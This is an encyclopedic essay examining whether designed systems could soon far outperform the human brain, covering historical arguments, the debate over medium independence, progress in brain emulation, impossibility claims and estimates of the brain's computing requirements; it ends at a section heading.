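# Whether designed, nonbiological systems could soon do the brain's cognitive work far faster and better than people

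## The argument and what it has to show

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) rest on a comparison between the human brain and machines. The brain is a physical object that thinks, so matter can think. The brain is also a product of evolution, with a fixed size, slow signals and a small energy supply, and a machine need not share those limits. Several writers have concluded that machines could match people at the brain's work and then do it much faster and better, and some have added that this will happen soon. Alan Turing made parts of the argument in 1950, and researchers at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind were still working out its consequences in 2026.

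Cognitive tasks are those whose difficulty lies in perceiving, remembering, learning, reasoning, planning or communicating. Working out how to get a sofa round a landing is a cognitive task, though carrying it upstairs mostly is not. Designed systems are nonbiological systems that people build, including those whose inner workings come from training on data rather than being written by hand.

### Carlsmith's version

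*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) sets out the argument in a few paragraphs, as background to a longer case about the dangers of AI. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, starts from the fact that people plan, learn, deduce, remember and cooperate in ways other species cannot. These abilities, together with inherited culture and technology, give people an unusual degree of control over their surroundings. He thinks the abilities are nowhere near any hard limit, because they depend on the brain, "an extremely specific and limited organ". It has a certain number of cells, runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull. Its signals are slow, its memory is finite, its parts are unreliable, and information gets in and out through narrow channels. Other possible systems, whether different brains or artificial ones, would escape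 some or all of these constraints, so they could very likely learn, reason and communicate much better than people can. In support, Carlsmith observes that cognitive ability already varies a good deal among people and across species, and that machines had already approached or passed people at calculation, game-playing and image recognition.

Carlsmith uses "more intelligent" to mean only better at things like planning, learning and remembering. One might object that no single scale covers all these abilities. He replies that houses also differ in many ways, yet a mansion can still be preferable to a shack. That is fair when one system leads on nearly every ability, but it doesn't settle how to rank a system that is far ahead at some tasks and behind at others.

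The passage is also carefully limited to *possible* systems, and it gives no price or date. Carlsmith addresses cost and timing in a separate premise, which he defends only briefly: by 2070 it will be possible and financially feasible to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research and strategy. So the passage covers the middle of the argument well, but the case that people can build such systems affordably, and by when, has to come mostly from other sources.

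### Neurons and networks

The limits on Carlsmith's list are largely limits of cells. A neuron is a cell that sends and receives signals, and the brain has around 100 billion of them. Its branches, called dendrites, collect signals from other neurons, and a long fibre called the axon carries the neuron's own signal away. A synapse is the junction where the end of one neuron's axon meets another neuron, usually at a dendrite, across a very thin gap. The brain has somewhere between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses.

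Pumps in a neuron's outer membrane maintain a voltage difference between the cell's inside and outside. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms rush through, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, runs down the axon. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred spikes a second, and they travel at no more than a few hundred metres a second.

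An artificial neural network keeps the outline of this arrangement but drops nearly all the chemistry. It is a program made of many simple units, each of which takes in numbers, multiplies each one by an adjustable strength (a parameter), adds up the results and passes on a new number. Training means repeatedly adjusting the parameters on data until the outputs improve, and running means using the finished model. Training takes far more computation than a single run. Carlsmith noted in Open Philanthropy's 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, trained on about 5 million games. Once a model is trained, anyone with the file can copy it without repeating the training.

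### From Turing to the present

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether an interrogator, exchanging typed messages with a person and a machine, could tell which was which. He also gave an early reason to think the material does not matter. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, designed in the nineteenth century but never completed, would have run on wheels and cards, yet with enough storage and speed it could have done anything an electronic computer can. Turing concluded that brains and computers are only superficially alike in using electricity. His point holds for computation, but it extends to the brain only if computation captures what the brain does when it thinks.

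Turing thought the hardware was close to adequate. He wrote that parts of the machines of 1950 already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and that the remaining problem was "mainly one of programming". Programming an adult mind by hand looked far too slow, so he proposed building a simple "child machine", teaching it, altering its design and keeping the alterations that helped. He compared this process to evolution but hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter who finds a weakness can think of a change to fix it.

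The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea that machines would far surpass people. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good held that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He was answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence when the usual method of making brains is easier. Good agreed that a machine with only human intelligence would be a poor bargain, but thought it fairly probable that double the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. He gave no argument for the factor of two. He also didn't consider whether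 each improvement might make the next one harder to find, which he would have had to do to justify "unquestionably".

Good expected the first such machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that would learn from reward and punishment, a better guess than most at the time. The roboticist Hans Moravec was less sure about the hardware than Turing had been. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) estimated that computers were still a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match nervous systems at seeing, hearing and the other things people do without effort. He thought that much of the field's trouble came from this shortfall and from researchers' reluctance to mention it.

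If computing power was what was missing, its falling price mattered. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the growth of computing into a general law of exponential progress and contrasted it with brains, which are limited to "a mere hundred trillion" connections. In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), he argued that machines that reach the human level will "necessarily soar past it" because they can immediately share whatever they learn, while a person who learns French cannot download it into a friend. This is a real advantage, but "necessarily" overstates it. Copying a French speaker's skill does not improve it. Copying spreads skills and lets one system collect many of them, but this does not show that the system would exceed the best person in each field.

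A system that does this work far faster and better than people is called a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped to fix the term's meaning in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where he used it for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person, such as holding a conversation. Researchers at a leading developer now use large organisations as the standard. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe artificial superintelligence as more capable than large groups of people working together. They are much more guarded than Kurzweil. They conclude that continued acceleration over the next years "cannot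 be ruled out", and they spend much of the paper on what might slow it down.

### The five premises

Each of these writers leans on a different part of the argument. Laid end to end, the parts come to five premises:

1. Nonbiological material can do the brain's cognitive work at a cost people can meet.
2. People can find a design that does it.
3. Such a system escapes limits that hold the brain back.
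4. It would therefore work far faster and far better than people.
5. This will happen soon.

The argument does not have to show that machines can be conscious, because its conclusion concerns performance on cognitive tasks. Anyone can judge a proof, a translation or a plan without knowing whether its maker felt anything. Turing accepted that consciousness is mysterious but denied that the mystery must be solved before answering whether machines can think. Bostrom's 1998 definition leaves open whether a superintelligence has experiences, and Kurzweil held that no objective test could settle the question. If some task did require consciousness and machines could not have it, they would keep failing at that task, and this would count against the first premise as any other failure would. Whether machines can feel still matters for other reasons, especially ethical ones.

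The first premise requires more than that physics permits a thinking machine, since such a machine could still be unaffordable. An estimate of the computing needed and its cost would help. Good made an early one. He supposed that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars apiece, which implies ten billion neurons. With the modern count of about 100 billion, the cost would be a trillion dollars. Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy uses FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a computer performs each second. He thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, and noted that a chip with about a tenth of that capacity cost around $10,000. Ten chips, for $100,000, would then be enough for the arithmetic, but not for memory or the movement of data, and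 Carlsmith stressed that the right software "may be very hard to create".

The second premise is that somebody can find the right program, since adequate chips do nothing without one. The useful evidence for this is a search method that people can afford to run and that produces better and better systems without anyone first having to understand how thinking works. Turing proposed such a method with his child machine. He had tried a small version, but admitted that he taught it only a few things, by means too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. The present candidate is the training of neural networks, so its record is the evidence to examine.

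A difference between brains and computers supports the third premise only if it removes a limit that was holding performance down. Good expected computers to gain something like a million-fold advantage over the brain in pulse rate, but he still thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", because the brain does so much at once. Moravec's complaint of 1978 supports Good's view. Turing's machines already had parts faster than neurons, yet nearly three decades later computers could barely see. Bostrom later listed several more machine advantages, from better learning algorithms to easy copying, and each needs the same check. A convincing result would show performance rising when engineers relax a single limit and leave the rest of the design unchanged.

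Whether a system is "far faster and far better" than people depends on which people it is compared with, since a program can beat paid volunteers and lose to specialists on the same test. The fourth premise therefore needs comparisons with named people, or at least with people of known skill, on the same task and with the same information. IBM's Deep Blue provided a model case when it beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The win proved little beyond chess, however, because Deep Blue could do nothing else that Kasparov could do. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) calculated that its special chips handled chess moves like a general computer running 3 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), while for any other purpose the machine had about a thousand.

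The claim that this could happen "soon" means little without a date and a threshold that an outsider could check. Turing gave both when he predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, but they say it is uncertain whether abilities will grow in proportion or much more slowly. Their growth rate becomes a forecast once someone states what a given amount of effective compute will be able to do. The fifth premise can also fail while the others hold. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, accepted that machines might one day vastly outperform the best human brains, but gave some credence to each of the possibilities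 that this would take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries.

### What the brain's existence proves

The brain is evidence for several of the argument's premises, but people often infer too much from it. It serves as what mathematicians call an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by giving an example. In 2009, Bostrom called the brain the one physical system already known to be capable of general intelligence. It takes up about a litre and a half and runs on about 20 watts, less than many light bulbs. The laws of nature therefore allow human-level thinking in that space and on that power, so such thinking does not inherently require a power station's output.

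Moravec drew a stronger conclusion in 1978. He argued that if evolution produced a thing, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult, and people should manage it in about the time other technologies have taken. He compared the case with flight, where birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and people far surpassed them within a few decades of the first aeroplanes. The comparison is good, but it gives his conclusion only limited support. Birds showed that feathers and muscle could fly, but people had to build aircraft to learn that wood, wire and a petrol engine could do it too, and could go faster than any bird. By Moravec's own figure, evolution also had two billion years to get from lifeless matter to a technological civilisation, so its success is weak evidence about what a laboratory can find in decades.

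The brain's existence also doesn't show whether much better thinking is possible. Carlsmith observes that people differ in ability, which shows that the typical brain falls short of the limit, but not how far above the best brains the limit lies.

Moravec pointed out that octopuses and squid evolved large brains independently of the vertebrates, and that their brains form a ring around the gullet. Birds can learn things that most mammals cannot, using regions of the forebrain that mammals lack. Evidently, more than one brain layout can support clever behaviour. But all these animals, like humans, think with living neurons, and no animal could show whether another material would work.

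## Whether thinking can be done without living tissue

No animal thinks without living cells, so the belief that a machine could think without them needs support from something other than animals. How much support it needs depends on what the machine is meant to have in common with a brain, and people use "brain-like" to describe at least three different aims.

Some people want to copy a brain through whole brain emulation, which means simulating a particular brain in enough detail that the simulation behaves as that brain would. A successful emulation of a retired piano teacher would remember her pupils, play the pieces she knows and hesitate where she does.

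Another approach is to take a principle by which brains see or learn and build it into a machine, without copying any particular person's brain. The networks that recognise objects in photographs began partly this way. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), they use a simplified version of an arrangement that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the visual cortex of cats, where successive layers of neurons respond to lines, then rough shapes, then whole images.

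The least demanding aim is to match people on tasks, producing results as good as theirs by any method. A pocket calculator does this for long division, though it doesn't divide the way people do. Much recent AI owes little to neuroscience. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots, as surprisingly powerful and very unlike brains. Transformers lack internal dynamics and cannot tell time.

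The argument that machines could soon far exceed people is about performance, so it requires only that machines can match the brain on tasks. Good's hundred-billion-dollar estimate was for simulating every neuron, and a cheaper method, if one works, would avoid that cost. Most objections from biology concern copying a brain or running its methods on chips. They undermine the larger argument only if one also assumes that no other method would work.

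### Medium independence

Turing's remark that Babbage's wheels and cards could have done the work of an electronic computer illustrates what philosophers now call medium independence. A process is medium-independent if different materials can carry it out without loss. John Haugeland brought the term into the philosophy of computing in 1985 and applied it to formal systems, such as chess, in which people or machines move tokens by explicit rules. If a bishop goes missing and the players use a cork instead, the same moves are legal. The material only has to supply enough distinguishable states, and Haugeland considered any other reason for preferring one material a matter of convenience.

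The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini uses medium independence to distinguish physical things that compute from those that don't. A laptop computes and a dinner plate doesn't, because a laptop follows rules that depend only on differences between its states, not on what those states are made of. He distinguishes this from multiple realisability, a weaker property. Manufacturers can make a mousetrap in many ways, but every version has to catch a mouse, which limits the materials. Digestion depends even more on its materials, because it consists of particular chemical changes to particular substances. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026), a conference abstract, also uses the digestion example. Piccinini groups the brain with the laptop. He argues that the rate and timing of a neuron's spikes are what matter, and that a silicon circuit could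 carry the same pattern.

Haugeland and Piccinini mean slightly different things by medium independence. Williams's *Two senses of medium independence* distinguishes descriptions that are abstract in the way a number is from descriptions that are abstract because they leave things out. Haugeland's formal systems are of the first kind, and Piccinini's accounts of brains are of the second. A description of a river can leave out its molecules, but the river won't necessarily behave as described. A formal system loses nothing when its material changes, but a description with omissions might lose a great deal, and only experiment can show how much.

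Some philosophers defend medium independence by pointing out that an answer is the same whether someone speaks it, types it or acts on it. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, replies that this confuses the output with the process behind it. A chess move is the same on a screen or a wooden board, but that doesn't show whether silicon could carry out the process a grandmaster's brain uses to choose it. She is right, and the distinction is useful to both sides, because copying a brain requires reproducing its process in another material, while matching it on tasks requires reproducing only its outputs.

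### Chirimuuta's argument from cost

A process that could in principle run in any material might still be ruinously expensive in most of them. Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, builds her case on this point. What a system does is practically medium-independent, in her terms, if two conditions hold:

1. Some formal description of the system can feasibly run in a fundamentally different material.
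2. That description is rich enough to account for all the abilities that observers have found in the system.

Chirimuuta's concept classes a process as practically medium-dependent if it can't feasibly be carried out in a fundamentally different medium, such as silicon instead of living cells. "Feasibly" means with the resources people could reasonably expect to have, without imagined technology. Chirimuuta observes, for example, that nobody could build a Babbage machine big and fast enough to run Microsoft Word. Turing had assumed "enough storage and speed", and her concept is a way of asking what resources that would take.

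In the brain's case the two conditions pull against each other. Existing neural-network models of brain areas run on ordinary chips, but they leave out the chemistry and reproduce only some of what those areas do. A model that tracked the molecules as well might reproduce everything, but Chirimuuta expects it to cost far too much to run. She also doubts that any description in between would meet both conditions, for a reason that comes from evolution:

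1. Nervous systems evolved under strict limits on energy and materials.
2. Signalling is cheapest when it exploits the particular properties of the material at hand.
3. The brain's signalling therefore exploits many particular properties of living cells.
4. A description that omits those properties will miss some of what the brain does, and one that includes them will cost too much to run in a fundamentally different material.
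5. So nobody can feasibly move the brain's full cognitive function out of living tissue.

She illustrates the second step with a forearm. Someone who signals only with "arm up" and "arm down" sends one bit at a time. Using the angle of the arm can send more, until the viewer can no longer tell neighbouring angles apart, but the angle code will not transfer to a lamp that only switches on and off. Digital engineers accept the unused signalling capacity. They restrict each component to two ranges of voltage, and then need fans and other equipment to stop heat from blurring them. In return, they get precision and a machine they can reprogram without rebuilding it. An earlier essay, *The case against medium independence* (Chirimuuta, 2024), compared this to sending messages with sheep by confining them between electric fences, when a more efficient shepherd would learn to read the movements of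 a free flock.

The first three steps are plausible. Chirimuuta draws on work by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who showed in 1998 that analogue computing can in principle use far less energy and far fewer parts than digital, though with more noise. She also cites the neuroscientists Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin, who argue that brains do most of their signalling with low-energy local chemical reactions and reserve energy-intensive spikes for fast messages over long distances.

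The fourth step is much less secure. Neurons use chemistry, but that doesn't establish how much chemistry a model has to include. A molecule with an intricate shape may do something simple for the network, such as making a group of cells easier to excite for a few seconds, and a model might then represent it with a single adjustable number. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists have not settled the matter. She cites a 2018 study by Anton Arkhipov and colleagues in which an extremely simplified model of a piece of cortex did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who runs a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, told Quanta Magazine that engineers can translate the idea of molecules into algorithms and need no actual chemistry. In preliminary work, his team found that artificial networks learned better when their neurons fired at different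 rates, a feature borrowed from biology that takes very little to add.

### What the chemistry does

Arguments that neurons can be replaced often rest on a thought experiment. In 1980 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined swapping a person's brain cells, one by one, for chips that gave the same outputs for the same inputs. He thought the person would very likely keep speaking as before.

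Cao objects that a neuron's inputs and outputs are chemical as well as electrical. A replacement would have to sense and release many chemicals, including some, like the gas nitric oxide, that diffuse through the tissue instead of crossing a synapse. It would also have to alter its own future responses as a neuron does. Adenosine triphosphate, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them. Astrocytes, which are not neurons and do not fire spikes, directly control some behaviour in fruit flies, including the startle response. Cao concludes that the brain's metabolism and its handling of information are so entangled that far fewer materials could do everything brain tissue does than philosophers used to suppose. Simulating the molecules instead would be hard, since following one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount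 of computing.

Experiments on the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* support her view. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes how a team led by Francesco Randi used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded the effects on others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often flowed differently from what the wiring diagram predicted, because chemicals also carried messages outside the synapses. A model built only from a perfect wiring diagram would therefore get some of the worm's signals wrong.

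*The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* proposes that certain neurotransmitters, the molecules that neurons release at synapses, are part of what the brain computes with. If that is correct, philosophers must accept that some thinking is not computation, that the brain does not compute in the sense of existing mathematical theories, or that some computation depends on its medium. The abstract starts from the claim that nobody has shown that neurotransmitters cannot play this role, which keeps the possibility open but is weak evidence for it. Philosophers who accepted any of these options would be revising a theory of computation, and they would still not know what resources it would take to get the same results in silicon.

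In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (Thagard 2022), the philosopher Paul Thagard argues that real information processing takes energy, and that how much it takes depends on the material, so saying that thinking is independent of its material isn't enough to establish that AI is feasible. This is a fair criticism, but it doesn't show that AI is infeasible, which would depend on how much energy AI needs.

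### Replies, and an allowance

Zoe Drayson, in a 2025 defence of medium independence, argues that objections from biology do not refute it. She accepts that the properties of neural tissue affect how the brain computes, but holds that computing means implementing a formal system, and that formal systems are not tied to any particular material. Chirimuuta replies that people invented digital computers to implement formal systems, whereas brains did not evolve for that purpose, so a neuroscientist's successful model does not show that the brain implements a formal system. Even if it does, she adds, that is little help if a version in another material needs "a data centre the size of Asia".

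Drayson and Chirimuuta are largely answering different questions. If Drayson is right, the nature of computation does not restrict the brain's computations to living cells. But the first premise of the larger argument also requires a price that people can afford, and a definition of computation cannot determine that price. Chirimuuta is right that the price matters, but she then has to show that it is too high.

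Piccinini and Neal Anderson reply more practically that artificial networks modelled on the visual system work, and that researchers use each to understand the other, so the same or similar computations evidently run in both. Chirimuuta responds that such networks match only a few of the abilities of the brain areas they model, and that they learn at very different rates from animals. The networks show that silicon can already do some of the brain's work, but not that it can do all of it. Even Cao, who doubts that anything but a brain could do everything a brain does, describes herself as agnostic or even optimistic about specific abilities under restricted conditions, and points to striking successes. Whether machines can match people on most tasks then depends on how many such abilities engineers can reproduce and whether they can make them work together.

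Engineers also work under looser energy limits than evolution did. An animal that needed a hundred times as much food to think would starve, but a company can buy a hundred times as much electricity if the work is worth more than the bill. Chirimuuta herself cites a comparison between a brain running on about 17 watts and a computing cluster drawing about two megawatts, and companies do build such clusters. The need to save energy may explain why the brain is so hard to separate from its material, but it does not follow that a less efficient system cannot do the same tasks.

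Chirimuuta argues that the waste would be too great even for companies. She notes that only the richest technology firms can run even very simplified neurons in brain-sized numbers, and infers that no one could afford to add realistic chemistry. But she admits that someone still has to estimate how much computing a circuit's chemical signalling would take. That estimate would show whether the obstacle is today's electricity supply or a demand for resources on a cosmic scale. Her evidence is therefore too weak to support her conclusion that human-like AI is infeasible on digital hardware, since the obstacle could be as large as she expects or several orders of magnitude smaller.

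Chirimuuta's conclusion also covers only human-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which she means a machine that has the whole integrated set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, and gets them by approximating the brain's own algorithms. She allows that artificial networks may come to have, and may already have, an "alien form of information processing" that people might want to call intelligence. Such processing is all that a system needs to match people on tasks. If it finds tumours on a scan as reliably as a radiologist, it has done the radiologist's task. Her argument would apply here only if the brain's way of doing some important task were the only practical one. Learning is perhaps the best candidate, since much of the chemistry she describes governs how connections between neurons change, but she does not argue that other methods of learning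 must fail.

### How far copying has got

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a "simulation" if it gives the same outputs as a brain, however it produces them, and an "emulation" if it produces them by reproducing the brain's own causes and effects at some chosen level of detail. They imagine a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood holiday that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent one, while a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

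They count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons, and they rate existing models on ten scales. None scores highly on all of them. Their account of the five animals that researchers have studied most comes to this:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, from several individuals | Crawling; zigzag movement towards a chemical |
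| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged; people are still correcting the tracing | Activity of an eye-movement circuit; swimming in response to a moving scene |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Responses of circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | Roughly 100 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | Activity in detailed pieces of cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
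| Human | Around 100 billion | About one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Feasibility tests near human scale, with simplified neurons |

The worm is the most instructive case because it should be easy to simulate. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, and an ordinary home computer is powerful enough to run the simulation. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a model that can crawl. BAAIWorm, from 2024, is much more detailed. It represents 136 of the worm's neurons, divides each into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long, and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The body's movements change the model's sensory input, and the simulated worm zigzags realistically towards a chemical. But its builders checked only five representative neurons against electrical recordings, and they tuned the synapses until the network's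 activity resembled a real worm's. The model does none of the other things worms do, such as learning to avoid a smell that came with harm.

The main obstacle for these projects is missing measurements. Nobody has recorded 90 per cent of the worm's neurons at once, and as many as half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. One group trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. They estimated from scaling that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. This complicates Chirimuuta's case, because copying has so far failed on an animal whose simulation takes almost no computing power, so computing demands cannot explain the failure. However, no worm simulation yet includes neuropeptides, a large family of signalling molecules of which the worm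 has over 300, so nobody has used one to test whether a model can safely leave the chemistry out.

Fruit-fly models suggest that a brain's wiring alone can explain some of what it does. Philip Shiu, one of the report's authors, led work published in 2024 on a model of more than 125,000 neurons from the fly's wiring map. Each was a simple unit that added up its inputs and fired at a threshold, and the transmitter it was thought to release determined its effect on other neurons. This crude model correctly predicted which neurons take part when a fly tastes sugar and extends its mouthparts, or cleans its antennae. That is good evidence that a description with little biological detail can capture some circuits. But these responses are quick and largely fixed, and a static model like this cannot show how a fly learns.

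For mammals, computing power has advanced further than knowledge of the brain's wiring. In November 2025 a Japanese and American team used the supercomputer Fugaku to run a model the size of a whole mouse cortex, with about nine million electrically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. Since the largest wiring map of mouse cortex covers a single cubic millimetre, the team had to fill in most of the connections from statistics. The run showed that a computer can handle a model of that size, but not that the model works like a mouse's cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one modern chip does arithmetic fast enough to simulate an entire mouse brain of simplified neurons, but has far too little memory.

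If machines match people soon, it probably won't be by copying the brain. Mapping has become far cheaper, from an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. But even at $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost around $10 billion and a human brain $10 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. A map would also leave out most of the molecular detail, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a living mammalian brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

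### Claims that it is impossible

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, argue that human-level AI is mathematically impossible, however much money or measurement goes into it. They say the brain is a complex system whose behaviour depends on a long history, not just the last step or two. They also say that averaging over time and space loses information that matters, and that any approximate model of such a system will drift from reality exponentially fast. In their view, the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which would require a model that predicts its behaviour. They conclude that because no one can have such a model, no one can build a machine that matches people, let alone one that surpasses them.

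In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, argues against the claim that emulating the brain is the only way to build artificial general intelligence. He says that most AI researchers want a system whose abilities fall somewhere in the human range and are not trying to reproduce any individual brain. Landgrebe and Smith defend a premise that would rule out even matching people on tasks, which most biological critics leave unstated, but they do so by setting the standard very high. They ask for the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, for example in self-driving cars. Human drivers fall well short of that, since they rely on partial and often mistaken models of the road. Rapaport thinks that any mind, natural or artificial, has to work with partial models because a complete one would overwhelm it.

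He also finds a gap in Landgrebe and Smith's mathematical argument. They review the known ways of modelling complex systems and find them all inadequate, but to prove impossibility they would have to rule out unknown ways as well, as Turing did in 1936 when he showed that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. They offer no comparable proof, and rely on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the claim that mathematics will not produce a suitable new method.

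Exponential drift does occur in many systems, including the weather. A weather model's forecast for a particular day becomes useless after a couple of weeks, yet the model goes on producing realistic weather. Similarly, an emulation of a brain might soon stop predicting what the original person would say next and still talk just as sensibly. Drift prevents anyone from forecasting a person's thoughts far ahead, but Landgrebe and Smith need it to prevent an emulation from thinking equally well, which it doesn't do.

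One of their more specific claims has held up poorly. They wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data to train a network that responds appropriately in any given conversation. By July 2023, Rapaport could reply that ChatGPT arguably responded that way. He denied that it understood what it was saying, but their claim was about whether a network could respond appropriately.

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, which shows how to construct, for any consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules strong enough for basic arithmetic, a true statement that those rules cannot prove. Penrose argued that if a mathematician's reasoning followed such a set of rules, the mathematician could construct the statement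 for those very rules and see that it is true, and so would know something that the rules cannot prove. He concluded that mathematical insight is not computation. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he looked for the source of this insight in quantum effects inside microtubules, tiny protein tubes found in neurons and other cells.

If Penrose were right, computers also could not match people at judging certain mathematical truths. But his argument has a well-known hole. Gödel's statement is guaranteed to be true only if the rules are consistent, so mathematicians have to know that their own rules are consistent before they can see that it is true. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in 1994 that the rules behind a person's mathematics might be far too complicated for anyone to survey, let alone check. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so their rules might not be consistent. Turing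 had already answered a simpler version of Penrose's argument in 1950. He granted that every particular machine has limits of this sort, but remarked that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of them. Rapaport is also unpersuaded by any of the published arguments that some part of cognition cannot be computed.

Few physicists or neuroscientists accept Penrose's proposal that thinking depends on an uncomputable physical process. Even if he were right, this would only rule out ordinary computers. An engineer who understood the process might be able to build a device that used it, and that device would not have to be alive.

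## How much computing and energy the brain's work requires

Whether people could afford a machine that does the brain's work depends on how much computing that work takes. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) summarises the most thorough public attempt so far to estimate this. He describes four ways of using the brain as evidence, which he investigated with help from more than 30 experts.

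He was looking for an amount of computing that would be enough, which is easier to find than the minimum. He compares this to studying an old bridge before building a new one. Counting its bricks shows how many are sufficient, but a better design might use far fewer. Likewise, a machine might need less computing than the brain's example suggests.

### Counting signals between cells

Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that adds up the computing needed to imitate the brain's cells. Cells do a vast amount of chemistry, and the difficulty lies in deciding how much of it to leave out. His rule is that a process inside a cell matters to a task only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can ignore the rest. The main calculation then runs as follows:

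1. The brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses.
2. An average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second.
3. So between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> spikes reach a synapse each second.
4. Modelling what each arrival does to the receiving neuron takes 1 to 100 FLOP.
5. The total is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

One FLOP is enough for a simple model in which each spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's total, and the other 99 allow for complications. Carlsmith allows another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires. For 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, that gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, the same range as before. The high end is enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which track charged atoms flowing through a neuron's membrane, but he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that much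 detail unnecessary.

The brain also learns, and it sends signals by means other than spikes, such as chemicals that spread through the tissue. Carlsmith thinks the computing needed for learning probably falls within the same range, partly because many of the changes behind learning are slow, though he counts it as a significant source of uncertainty. He accepts that the other signals may matter to what the brain does, but he argues that they add little to the computing required because they are slower, less precisely aimed or rarer than spikes. For example, if a chemical takes several seconds to drift through a region, a computer doesn't need to recalculate its effect at every synapse every millisecond.

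The result depends heavily on the firing rate. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) reaches between 8.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> and 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s by multiplying 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations per spike and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes a second. That firing rate is a theoretical maximum, set by the brief pause a neuron needs after each spike. With Carlsmith's average rates, the same multiplication gives roughly 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. A better reason for a high figure is that a digital model might have to update every synapse at short, regular intervals, whether or not a spike arrives. A thousand updates a second would require 10<sup>17</sup> or 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, but programmers can often avoid this by calculating only when an event, such as a spike, occurs.

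### Scaling up from a part

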